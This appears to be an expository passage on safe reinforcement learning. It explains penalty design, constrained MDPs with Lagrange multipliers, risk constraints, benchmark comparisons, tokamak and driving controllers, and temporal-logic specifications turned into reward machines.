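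The formula is useful mainly as a guide. Calculating D and K requires knowledge of every possible policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues replaced them with an estimate based on the returns seen in training. They define K as the smallest difference between any two policies, which, read literally, makes K zero whenever two different policies are equally safe. The formula is also designed to minimise the probability of failure rather than keep it within a limit, so a route with a crash risk of 0.09 per cent would beat the long route, with its 0.1 per cent, even if it earned 1 point and the long route earned 8.

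### Penalties that arrive late

Discounting shrinks penalties as well as rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty of 1,000 that is 500 steps away counts for about 6.6 points. If the robot makes 50 decisions a second, those 500 steps take 10 seconds, the time between leaving the kerb at step 400 and a collision at step 900.

This does little harm if the robot can still avoid the collision at step 890, when the penalty has 90 per cent of its weight. It matters if the collision became inevitable when the robot left the kerb. The factor γᵀ in the threshold formula accounts for this, because T counts only the steps after failure has become inevitable. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 13 is enough when failure follows within 10 steps, but the formula gives about 15,300 when it can take 500.

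The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. Eight of the 10 driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail used a factor of 0.99, as far as they could establish, but the known step lengths ranged from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds. At that factor, a penalty loses half its weight after 69 steps, which is 2.3 seconds with the shortest step and more than two minutes with the longest. One paper used a factor of 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second. Its 100-point penalty for a collision five seconds ahead was discounted to about half a point, while a single step at 60 kilometres per hour earned 60 points.

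A discount factor closer to 1 preserves more of the penalty but can slow learning. It can even raise the threshold if the robot loses points at every step while it waits safely, because more of those losses then count against the safe states.

Another option is to penalise an earlier event. When one doomed state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the first. For the robot in Tallinn, a penalty for being in the roadway while traffic has right of way would arrive seconds before any collision. It would also apply to collision-free crossings, so the designers would have to decide how many of these they are willing to discourage to prevent a crash.

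## Limits on accumulated cost: constrained reinforcement learning

No fixed penalty makes a crash risk of 1 per cent the only optimum for the robot with two routes. Engineers can instead write the 1 per cent into the problem and let the training algorithm find the price. They then use a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process. One is a cost signal c(s, a) that counts or measures violations separately from the reward. The other is a limit d on how much cost may accumulate. The task is to

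maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) | π ] ≤ d

The robot's cost is 1 at the moment of a crash, which ends the mission, and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the expected cost is the crash probability, and the limit d is 0.01. The delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues trained could have one cost signal for collisions, with a limit of 0.1, and another for steps in unsafe zones, with a limit of 20. Nobody would have to decide how many unsafe steps are as bad as a collision. The limit of 20 would still apply only to the average across missions.

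A limit on discounted cost can fail to capture the safety requirement, because discounting shrinks late costs just as it shrinks late penalties. At γ = 0.99, a policy that crashed at step 500 in every mission would still meet a discounted-cost limit of 0.01. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, defines the limit on discounted cost but sensibly tests policies on the undiscounted total.

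### Raising and lowering the price

The most common training method puts a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on the cost. If V(π) is a policy's expected return and C(π) its expected cost, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the policy with the highest L is the one that earns the most under the reward r − λc. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can look for it, and λ acts as an ordinary penalty. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, describe a procedure that adjusts this penalty automatically:

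1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Train a policy on the reward r − λc.
3. Run the policy and measure its average cost C.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η sets the size of the adjustment.
5. Go back to step 2.

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. It stops at zero because a negative multiplier would reward violations.

Suppose η is 1,000 for the two-route robot. The short route exceeds the limit by 0.01, so λ rises by 10 each round. After 11 rounds it reaches 110, which is above the switching point of about 105, and the robot takes the long route. The risk is now 0.009 below the limit, so λ falls to 101 and the robot returns to the short route. The robot keeps switching, and in the long run it takes the short route in 9 rounds out of 19 (47 per cent), because 9 rises of 10 cancel out 10 falls of 9. This gives an average risk of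 exactly 1 per cent, but engineers who stop the training and keep the latest policy get a risk of either 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

Step 3 also needs enough missions to measure the cost. If the limit is 0.4 crashes per million missions, a policy with ten times the permitted risk would complete 96 per cent of 10,000-mission rounds without a crash, and each of those rounds would lower the multiplier.

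### The duality gap

For any multiplier, the highest possible L is at least the return of the best policy within the limit, because the term −λ(C − d) is never negative for that policy. Each multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on the best return within the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and that best return.

Paternain and colleagues prove that this gap is zero under two conditions. The rewards must be bounded, and at least one policy must meet every limit with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition. In the robot's case, the lowest bound is at λ ≈ 105.3, where L is about 8.95 for both routes:

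short route: 10 − 105.3 × 0.01 ≈ 8.95

long route: 8 + 105.3 × 0.009 ≈ 8.95

Taking the short route on 47 per cent of missions also earns about 8.95 points on average.

The proof relies on mixing. For any two policies, there is a third whose return and cost are weighted averages of theirs, so a graph of the best return against the permitted cost never falls below a straight line between two of its points. Without mixing, the lowest bound can be higher than the best permitted return. If the robot had to use one route for all its missions, the best permitted choice would be the third route considered earlier, with a risk of 1 per cent and a return of 8.9 points. The lowest bound would still be 8.95, leaving a gap of 0.05.

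The theorem establishes only that two numbers are equal, and an engineer needs more than that. Step 2 is a full reinforcement learning problem, and the convergence proof assumes that training always comes within a fixed distance of the best solution. For policies represented by neural networks, the bound on the gap is proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can match any given policy. At γ = 0.99, ε/(1 − γ) equals 100ε. Paternain and colleagues also note that most networks in the literature output only the mean of an action and sometimes its variance. Such a network could not represent a policy that passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, without ever steering at it.

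They tested the procedure on an agent that had to cross a river in a grid world. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. The gap almost vanished when a shortest-path algorithm solved step 2 exactly, and shrank more slowly when each round used a single small training step. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases, but it failed when its policy had to treat each large block of the grid as a single state.

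### Average missions and actual missions

Sending 47 per cent of missions by the short route meets the 1 per cent limit on average, but each of those missions has a 2 per cent risk of a crash. This is acceptable if the hazard analysis set a crash rate for the whole fleet. If it requires every mission to have a risk of at most 1 per cent, the robot breaks the requirement on nearly half its missions and should always take the long route. The operator could choose the route at random before each mission, with the same 47 per cent chance of the short one, and argue that every mission has a 1 per cent risk before the choice is made, but this would not make people along the short route any safer.

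Tomilin and colleagues require the cost limit to hold from every starting state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the more common version, which limits the average cost over starting states. Under the averaged version, a robot can offset dangerous deliveries at night with very safe ones by day.

Costs can also vary widely between missions that start identically. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent earns one point and causes one unit of damage each time it goes left, until it goes right. If the expected damage may be at most 5, an optimal policy is to go left with a probability of 5/6 at each step. The damage then averages 5, but it exceeds 5 in 33 per cent of episodes and 10 in 13 per cent. An agent that goes left exactly five times earns the same average reward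 and never causes more than 5 units of damage, but it has to count its moves.

### A requirement that no weights can produce

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that monitors two sites. From a central area it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. It can achieve this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability, which puts it in each place a third of the time.

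Suppose engineers try to get this behaviour from a single reward that gives 1 point per step in the centre, λ₁ at the first site and λ₂ at the second.

- If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the centre at every opportunity. It spends half its time there, which leaves at most a quarter for one of the sites.
- If the higher weight is above 1, the best policy stays at that site forever.
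- If one weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the robot has no reason to visit the second of these sites.
- If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same, including one that never leaves the first site.

The duality gap is zero here too, and the optimal multipliers are both 1, but knowing them doesn't help find the policy. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a constrained one often needs randomness. At the optimal multipliers, the policy engineers want can therefore tie with policies they don't want, just as the robot's two routes tie at a penalty of 105.

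Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adding the multipliers to the state. During training, the robot encounters many combinations of λ₁ and λ₂ and learns one policy that covers them all. During operation, the multipliers keep changing as in step 4, so they record how far behind the robot is. If the robot has spent too little time at the first site, λ₁ rises until the policy sends it there, and falls again once the robot has caught up.

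They prove that a robot run in this way meets its limits in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to η. In a simulation, the robot had to spend 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time at four sites, and it met these requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

This method suits requirements on shares of time because the robot can make up a shortfall later. It works much less well for crashes because, with a 1 per cent limit, the multiplier would rise only after a real crash, and 99 missions without one would bring it back down.

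### Can one number express every goal?

Many reinforcement learning researchers assume the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. The monitoring robot is a counterexample if the reward can depend only on the robot's current state and action.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward of this kind makes exactly those policies optimal. For example, suppose a robot may keep to the left on every street or to the right on every street, but must not mix the two. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then left and right are both optimal on each street, so mixing them is optimal too. Adding the robot's earlier choice to the state would allow a reward that penalizes mixing.

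*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out conditions under which a person's preferences correspond to a reward. One condition, independence, requires that an operator who prefers plan A to plan B still prefers A when both plans have the same chance of being replaced by a third. A limit on crash risk violates this condition. With a 1 per cent limit, the operator prefers the long route to the short one. But if the robot stays at the depot on half of its missions, the short route's overall risk is 1 per cent, which is permitted. It also earns 5 points on average against the long route's 4, so the operator now prefers the short route.

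In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2023) extended the negative results. They found that Markovian rewards cannot express most tasks that combine several objectives or involve an attitude to risk.

These results matter less if engineers need only one acceptable policy. A penalty of 200 keeps the two-route robot on the long route, well within its limit, though it earns about one point less per mission than it would with the best permitted mix. But for the monitoring robot, no choice of weights reliably produces an acceptable policy.

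### Limits on more than the average

Let C now stand for the total cost of a single mission. In an earlier example, 80 per cent of the delivery vehicle's missions had 5 unsafe steps and 20 per cent had 60. Whether this is acceptable depends on the type of limit:

| Type of limit | Formula | Result for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 20 | Average of 16: passes |
| Chance constraint | P(C > 20) ≤ 0.1 | Probability of 0.2: fails |
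| Conditional value at risk | average C in the worst 10% of missions ≤ 20 | Average of 60: fails |
| Every mission | P(C ≤ 20) = 1 | Fails |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share α of missions. Its usual formula is

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α }

where the best ν is the cost at which the worst share begins. A CVaR limit is stricter than a chance constraint with the same numbers. If more than 10 per cent of missions had over 20 unsafe steps, the worst 10 per cent would average more than 20. It also distinguishes between 21 unsafe steps and 200, which a chance constraint treats alike.

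*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses the name differently, for a limit on E[max(C − d, 0)], the excess over d averaged across all missions. For the vehicle, this average is 0.2 × 40 = 8 steps.

A fifth type of constraint applies at every step and has the form P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for all t. Wachi and colleagues note that the threshold dₜ can vary over time, as a speed limit does during a drive. This constraint suits hazards that engineers can recognise in a single moment, but not ones that build up over time.

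*Saute RL* (2022) describes the limit on every mission as much stronger than limits on the average or on CVaR. The method trains for this limit by adding the remaining safety budget to the state. Jiang and colleagues similarly add the cost so far. Either addition gives the policy the count that the delivery vehicle's policy lacked.

Jiang and colleagues then subtract λ times the total cost from the return of every mission that exceeds the limit d, and nothing from the others. They prove that the optimal policy exceeds the limit with a probability of at most α if

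λ ≥ (Ψ\* − Ψ̄) / (αd)

where Ψ\* is the best return without any limit and Ψ̄ is the best return of a policy that never exceeds it. A violation costs at least λd, and violating can gain at most Ψ\* − Ψ̄, so frequent violations don't pay. With a difference of 5 points, a limit of 20 steps and α = 0.1, λ has to be at least 2.5. Like the earlier ceiling on crash risk, this is a guarantee for optimal policies only, and the actual risk may be far below α.

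### Turning a chance constraint into an expected cost

Most algorithms for CMDPs accept only limits on expected cost. To use them for a chance constraint, engineers can apply the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one event is no greater than the sum of the events' probabilities:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ Σ P(step t is unsafe) = E[number of unsafe steps]

If the expected number of unsafe steps per mission is at most 0.01, then at most 1 per cent of missions contain any. When the only unsafe step is a crash that ends the mission, the expected number equals the probability of a crash, so limiting either has the same effect. When unsafe steps come in runs, the limit on the expected number is too strict. If a robot that wrongly enters the road stays there for 100 steps, a limit of 0.01 allows this in only one mission in 10,000, which is 100 times stricter than the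 required 1 per cent.

The conversion can rule out every policy. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proves that every policy within the converted limit satisfies the original chance constraint. But it guarantees that such a policy exists only if some policy has a risk as low as δ divided by the number of steps. For δ = 1 per cent and 1,000 steps, that is one mission in 100,000. With discounting, the condition is even stricter. Guaranteeing safety for 500 steps at γ = 0.99 requires a policy with a risk of about one in 1.5 million. These figures allow for the worst case, in which a robot that becomes unsafe stays unsafe, and many tasks don't need a risk this low.

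Engineers can avoid much of this by assigning a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step of each mission and 0 to every other step. The expected cost then equals the probability of a violation. The state must record whether a violation has already occurred, and after the first one, the policy is not penalized for staying unsafe unless another term does so.

Another option is to train on the probability of a violation directly. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) score each trajectory by whether it stayed in the safe set throughout. Each update moves the policy as far as possible toward higher return, subject to a condition designed to keep that probability within the limit. They prove that, with high probability, any excess over the limit during training stays below a bound that depends on the bias of their estimates and the number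 of trajectories.

By the proof's formula, each update takes about 120,000 trajectories to estimate the violation probability to within one percentage point, with a 1 per cent chance of missing that margin. Estimating how to change the policy takes even more. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all the proof's assumptions. Even so, they transferred policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and to a small drone, which flew between waypoints without colliding.

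### How often trained policies stay within the limit

Tomilin and colleagues compared eight training methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. The costs came from events such as touching hazards, exceeding a speed limit or putting a forbidden leg on the ground. The team trained each method ten times per setting and counted it as safe if its final policies had an average cost below 25 per episode.

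| Method | Safe settings | Settings with the highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| Restricted policy updates (FOCOPS) | 83% | 6 |
| Multiplier with a PID controller | 79% | 1 |
| Penalty that grows after violations (P3O) | 71% | 8 |
| Alternating between reward and cost (CRPO) | 58% | 3 |
| Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| Safety budget in the state (Sauté) | 25% | 1 |
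| No constraint | 12% | 2 |

The adjustable multiplier met the limit almost twice as often as the fixed penalty, which is good evidence for adjusting the penalty during training, although a different fixed penalty might have done better. The Sauté method is designed to meet the strictest type of limit but usually failed to meet even the average one, so formulating the problem with a stricter limit does not guarantee a safe policy. The reward rankings are less reliable. On one task, changing a general training setting raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put it ahead of FOCOPS.

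A known weakness of Lagrangian training is that the multiplier reacts late. It rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, and it may still be high when the policy is safe again, so the cost swings back and forth. *SGPC* (2026) reports that such swings near the limit are common. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add an immediate correction whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The effective multiplier becomes

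λ + αw × max(C − d, 0)

where α sets the strength of the correction. The weight w is small when a slight change to the policy would change the cost a lot, which helps prevent overshooting.

In tests on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25, CSPO's average cost near the end of training was below the limit on every task, while PPO-Lagrangian's was above it on four. Three of those four averages were less than 2 units over the limit, and the fourth was 5.5 over. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO's average costs were between 23.4 and 24.4, so a large share of individual episodes could still have exceeded 25.

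Policies can also exceed the limit for much of their training before settling near it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured this for three ways of adjusting the multiplier. In a task where a simulated car has to press buttons, the violation rate during training was 90 per cent with the standard method, 85 per cent with a PID controller and 50 per cent with the paper's own method, which uses a technique from control engineering for cancelling disturbances. Such rates are tolerable in a simulator but rule out training these policies on a street.

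*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts violations per episode, which is closer to what a safety requirement specifies. It compares two methods, Safe AD and A-Lag. On a simulated running-robot task, A-Lag had the lower average cost but exceeded its budget more often, in 15.8 per cent of episodes against 12.3 per cent. Its violations were smaller, at about 13 units each against 20. On another task, A-Lag exceeded the budget about half as often as Safe AD, but each violation was twice as large, so the average excess across all episodes was the same. Which method is safer therefore depends on whether the requirement limits the average cost, the frequency of violations or their size.

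### Language models

Wachi and colleagues point to the same problem in language models, which should be helpful without being harmful. Their example is *Safe RLHF* (2023), in which Dai and colleagues asked people to judge answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They then trained the language model to maximise the average reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost within a limit.

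That average covers all prompts, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. Peng and colleagues raised this objection in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). To prevent this, they replaced the average limit with a limit on each prompt and penalised only the violations.

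## Rewards built from rules and formal specifications

A limit on average cost lets good missions make up for bad ones. Engineers can instead write a rule into the reward, so that the controller receives none while it breaks the rule.

### Paying only while a condition holds

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields to produce nuclear fusion. Higher plasma pressure gives more fusion power, but it can set off a tearing instability, in which the magnetic field breaks up and the plasma may collapse. Even a few of these collapses, called disruptions, can irreversibly damage a large machine.

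Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. It adjusts the heating power and the shape of the plasma, and its reward is

R = β_N, if T < k

R = k − T, otherwise

where β_N is the normalised plasma pressure. T is the "tearability", a score from 0 to 1 that a neural network gives to the likelihood of a tearing instability 25 milliseconds later. The threshold k was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7.

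With the threshold k at 0.5 and a pressure of 2.3, a step with a tearability of 0.49 earns 2.3 points, and a step with 0.51 loses 0.01. Almost all of the deterrent is the lost pressure reward. In training, the network made one prediction for each action, so an action below the threshold always scored higher than one above it. If outcomes were random, the reward would again involve a trade-off between higher pressure and the risk of crossing the threshold. Raising the pressure from 2.0 to 2.3 would still increase the expected reward if it pushed the tearability over the threshold on fewer than about 11 per cent of steps, even with the largest possible deduction.

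The score ranks plasma states by danger, and nobody derived the threshold k from a tolerable disruption rate, so k is not an accepted risk of disruption either. If a score of 0.5 meant an independent 50 per cent chance of tearing every 25 milliseconds, a plasma held at that score would survive for one second about once in a trillion attempts. The plasma controlled at k = 0.5 stayed just below that score and survived to the planned end of the experiment.

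The controller with k = 0.7 also kept the plasma stable, but the one with the strictest threshold, 0.2, did not. It cut the heating power so often that it kept reaching a minimum that the operators had set separately and not included in the training. When the network predicted an instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, the controller commanded a further power cut, but the minimum prevented it. Seo and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal threshold, but one experiment per threshold can't establish where it lies. Including the minimum power in the training would address the failure more directly than adjusting the threshold.

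Wang, So and colleagues (2024), in *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, made limits on eight quantities an input to the policy, so operators can change them without retraining it. In simulation, the controller shuts down a plasma while respecting these limits. It had trouble with a stricter limit on how fast the plasma's energy may change, even when they increased the penalty. They suspect that in some cases no action could have met that limit, so changing the reward would not have helped.

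Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, replaced the learned policy with a microwave heating pattern chosen before each experiment to maximise the predicted time until tearing. This stabilised four of eight experiments on DIII-D. They object that earlier methods, including Seo and colleagues', lower energy output by cutting beam power, and also add torque. The objection about beam power applies to the controller with k = 0.2, but Seo and colleagues report that they held the torque fixed.

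### Route progress and infractions in CaRL

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, applied gates to driving. Many driving rewards add up separate terms for speed, position and orientation. Theirs pays only for progress along the route:

rₜ = RCₜ × Π pₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one step, so a whole trip is worth at most 100 points. Each factor pₜ is 1 while the car obeys a minor rule, such as the speed limit, and below 1 while the car breaks that rule. A collision or other major infraction ends the episode. T is an extra deduction of 1 point for collisions and running red lights, and 0 otherwise.

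With multiplication, a car can't earn back the points it loses by speeding, because it can drive each part of the route only once. It also can't collect points by standing still. Cars trained with an older reward called Roach sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because that reward gave them points for having the right speed, which at a red light is zero. They let the short green phase pass and collected more points at the next red light.

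Jaeger and colleagues make three arguments for simple rewards. The total reward is finite, so the policy cannot keep collecting it forever. The reward specifies what the car should achieve but not how, so a mediocre hand-written driving rule cannot limit the car's performance. The best policy for the reward is also the best policy for the benchmark.

The drawback is that the car gets fewer hints. With 256 steps in each batch of training data, the simple reward gave a driving score of 21, against 34 for the Roach reward. With 1,024 steps, the simple reward reached 38 and the Roach reward fell to 2, because the cars settled for standing still in a good position. Larger batches let Jaeger and colleagues train on 300 million steps, with these results on a benchmark in the CARLA simulator:

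| Driving system | Type | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 |

PDM-Lite had an advantage because it knew which dangerous situation was coming. On nuPlan, a simulator built from real drives, CaRL scored 91.3 when other cars replayed their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted to it. These were the best results of any purely learned system, though a rule-based one scored slightly higher, at 92.8 and 92.1. All the tests took place in simulation, with perfect information about the surroundings.

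These scores are little help in judging whether the reward tolerates too much risk. By the test that Knox and colleagues applied to older driving rewards, it does, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that it doesn't discourage driving early in training. The loss of the remaining route deters crashes, but this deterrent shrinks as the car advances. With 2 per cent of the route left, a collision lowers the total by at most 3 points, although it hurts a pedestrian just as much as a collision at the start. On nuPlan, where the simulation continues after the car has finished its route, Jaeger and colleagues had to add a bonus for every step without a major infraction.

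### Priority orderings

A priority ordering, or lexicographic ordering, compares policies on the most important rule first. A lower rule counts only if the policies tie on every rule above it. If avoiding crashes outranks task reward, the robot with two routes takes the long one, which has a crash risk of 0.1 per cent, however much task reward it would get on the short one.

No single penalty reproduces this ordering for every possible route. The ordering ranks a route with a risk of 0.09 per cent and a return of 1 point above the long route, which earns 8. A penalty C agrees only if

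1 − 0.0009C > 8 − 0.001C

which requires C to be above 70,000. If the safer route's risk were 0.099 per cent, C would have to exceed 700,000.

A strict ordering would also keep the robot at the depot, where it runs no risk. Engineers can avoid this by treating all policies with a risk below 1 per cent as tied on the first rule. With one safety rule, the problem is then the same as maximising return under a limit. With several, the ordering also determines which rule the robot should break when it cannot satisfy them all, which separate limits do not. For example, a car may cross a solid line to get past a fallen tree, but it may not hit a cyclist to stay in its lane.

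The right ranking is not always obvious. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Cho and Oh in which a planner had a ranked list of formal rules and learned from expert behaviour how far to satisfy each one. CaRL's deduction T is weaker than a ranking. It makes a collision worse than an infraction that only ends the episode, but enough progress can still outweigh the deduction.

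### From a sentence to an automaton

Some requirements concern the order of events, which a reward for individual steps cannot capture. For example, a delivery robot might be required to reach its goal, never enter a forbidden zone, and return to charge whenever its battery is low. A warning it received ten minutes ago may affect whether it should head for the charger now.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such requirements. Engineers first choose statements that are true or false at each step, here *goal*, *zone*, *low* and *charge*. They combine them with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→), and with operators for time:

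- F *a*: *a* is true now or at some later step.
- G *a*: *a* is true now and at every later step.
- X *a*: *a* is true at the next step.
- *a* U *b*: *a* stays true until *b* becomes true, which must happen.

The requirement becomes

F goal ∧ G ¬zone ∧ G (low → F charge)

Writing it down exposes a gap. The last part sets no deadline, so a robot that charges a week after the warning satisfies it.

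The next step is to translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of each step and stores only the information needed to evaluate the formula. Here, it stores whether the robot has reached the goal and whether a charge is due.

| State | Battery low, away from charger | At charger | At goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Out, charge due | Out | Done |
| Out, charge due | Out, charge due | Out | Done, charge due |
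| Done | Done, charge due | Done | Done |
| Done, charge due | Done, charge due | Done | Done, charge due |

The automaton starts in "Out". If the robot enters the zone, the automaton moves from any state to a fifth one, "Failed", and stays there. When a mission has a fixed end, the robot has met the requirement if the automaton is in "Done" then. If the robot runs forever, the automaton has to return to "Done" again and again.

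Engineers then combine this state with the robot's own to form a product Markov decision process. A robot with 10,000 states has up to 50,000 in the product. The policy's input now includes whether a charge is due, so it can respond to the earlier warning.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that assigns rewards. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states, and a rule that assigns a reward to each of the robot's transitions depending on the machine's state. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with a single state.

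For a mission with a fixed end, the simplest reward is 1 if the automaton finishes in "Done" and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return equals the probability of meeting the requirement, and the designer has no weights to choose.

This reward is hard to learn from because an untrained robot almost never earns it. To help the robot learn, engineers can add a point each time it charges when a charge is due and deduct a point each time a charge becomes due. Without the deduction, the robot could earn unlimited points by repeatedly running its battery down and recharging, but with it, the points cancel out over each cycle.

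A more serious problem is that the formula counts all failures alike. A robot that completes 95 per cent of its missions and enters the zone in the other 5 per cent scores 0.95. One that completes 90 per cent and merely arrives late in the rest scores 0.90, although it is the safer robot. Engineers can keep the safety part separate by assigning a cost of 1 to moving to "Failed" and setting a limit on that cost. The tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) makes the same separation in a small Pac-Man game. The reward is 100 for collecting the food and −1 otherwise, and avoiding the ghost is a separate safety property.

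### Scoring how close a trajectory came

LTL gives a yes or no for each trajectory. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time limits, so the charging rule can become

G (low → F[0, 120] charge)

which requires the robot to reach the charger within 120 seconds of each warning.

STL also gives each trajectory a robustness score, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. The usual definition builds the score up from the parts of the formula:

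- For "distance ≥ 0.25", the score is the distance minus 0.25.
- For "not", it is the same score with the opposite sign.
- For "and" and "always", it is the lowest of the scores involved.
- For "or" and "eventually", it is the highest.

Suppose a drone has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and its distances during a flight are 1.20, 0.60, 0.31 and 0.90 metres. Its robustness is the smallest distance minus the required distance, or 0.31 − 0.25 = 0.06. If the smallest distance had been 0.20, the robustness would have been −0.05. Training can use the size of a violation, since a policy that falls short of the required distance by 5 centimetres gets a better score than one that falls short by 20.

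The score rates a whole trajectory, so engineers have to adapt it to methods that need a reward at each step. Manganaris and colleagues describe two solutions. Aksaray and colleagues extended each state to include the last *n* states, which works for rules that can be checked over a fixed number of steps. Li and colleagues scored complete episodes and searched for the policy with the best scores. They also used this approach on real robot arms.

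Maximising average robustness can favour a policy that violates the requirement more often. Suppose one policy has a robustness of 1.0 on 90 per cent of flights and −0.1 on the rest, and another has 0.1 on every flight. The averages are 0.89 and 0.1, so training would favour the first policy, even though it violates the requirement on one flight in ten and the second never does.

Taking the lowest score also implicitly weights the requirements by their units. If a formula sets a minimum distance in metres and a minimum battery level in per cent, a shortfall of 0.2 metres scores −0.2 and a shortfall of 3 percentage points scores −3. The battery determines the overall score only because of the units. Engineers have to rescale the quantities, which means deciding what shortfall in distance is as bad as a shortfall of one percentage point in charge.

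### When no discounted reward will do

Requirements are easy to translate into rewards when the mission has a fixed length. For tasks without one, most algorithms rely on discounting, and Alur and colleagues prove that discounting cannot preserve even the simplest requirements. Whatever rewards and discount factor the engineers choose, under some transition probabilities the policy with the highest return is not the most likely to reach the goal. The same is true of staying safe forever. Both results hold even if the rewards come from a reward machine or depend on the entire history.

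Their proof compares a fast, risky action with a slow, certain one. Suppose the risky action has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the goal at once and otherwise never reaches it, while the slow action always reaches it but takes 1,000 steps on average. With 1 point for arriving and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the risky action is worth about 0.9 points and the slow one about 0.09. Raising γ to 0.99999 makes the slow action worth more, at 0.99 points. But even then, it would be worth only about 0.01 if it took 10 million steps on average. Since engineers don't know the transition probabilities in advance, they cannot choose a discount factor that is certain to be high enough.

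The long-run average reward per step avoids this problem. If a machine gives a reward of 0 until the robot reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards, the long-run average is 1 if the robot ever arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average is the probability of arriving. For safety, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 from then on.

Average rewards also need memory to capture some requirements. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a car that visits once and then drives in a loop forever gets the same average reward as a car that drives in that loop and never visits, because the average depends only on the loop. A reward machine that counts visits can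 distinguish the two cases by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

Alur and colleagues found that even average-reward machines cannot capture some requirements if the machines receive only labels such as *charge*. One such requirement is "visit the charger infinitely often", because a robot that visits ever more rarely still satisfies it but may receive a low average reward. They left open whether a machine with access to the robot's states and actions could succeed, and Le and colleagues proved that it can, for every LTL formula. Their machine records which transitions the robot has made so far and uses them to compute where the robot could stay forever while satisfying the formula. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot keeps to such a region in a prescribed way.

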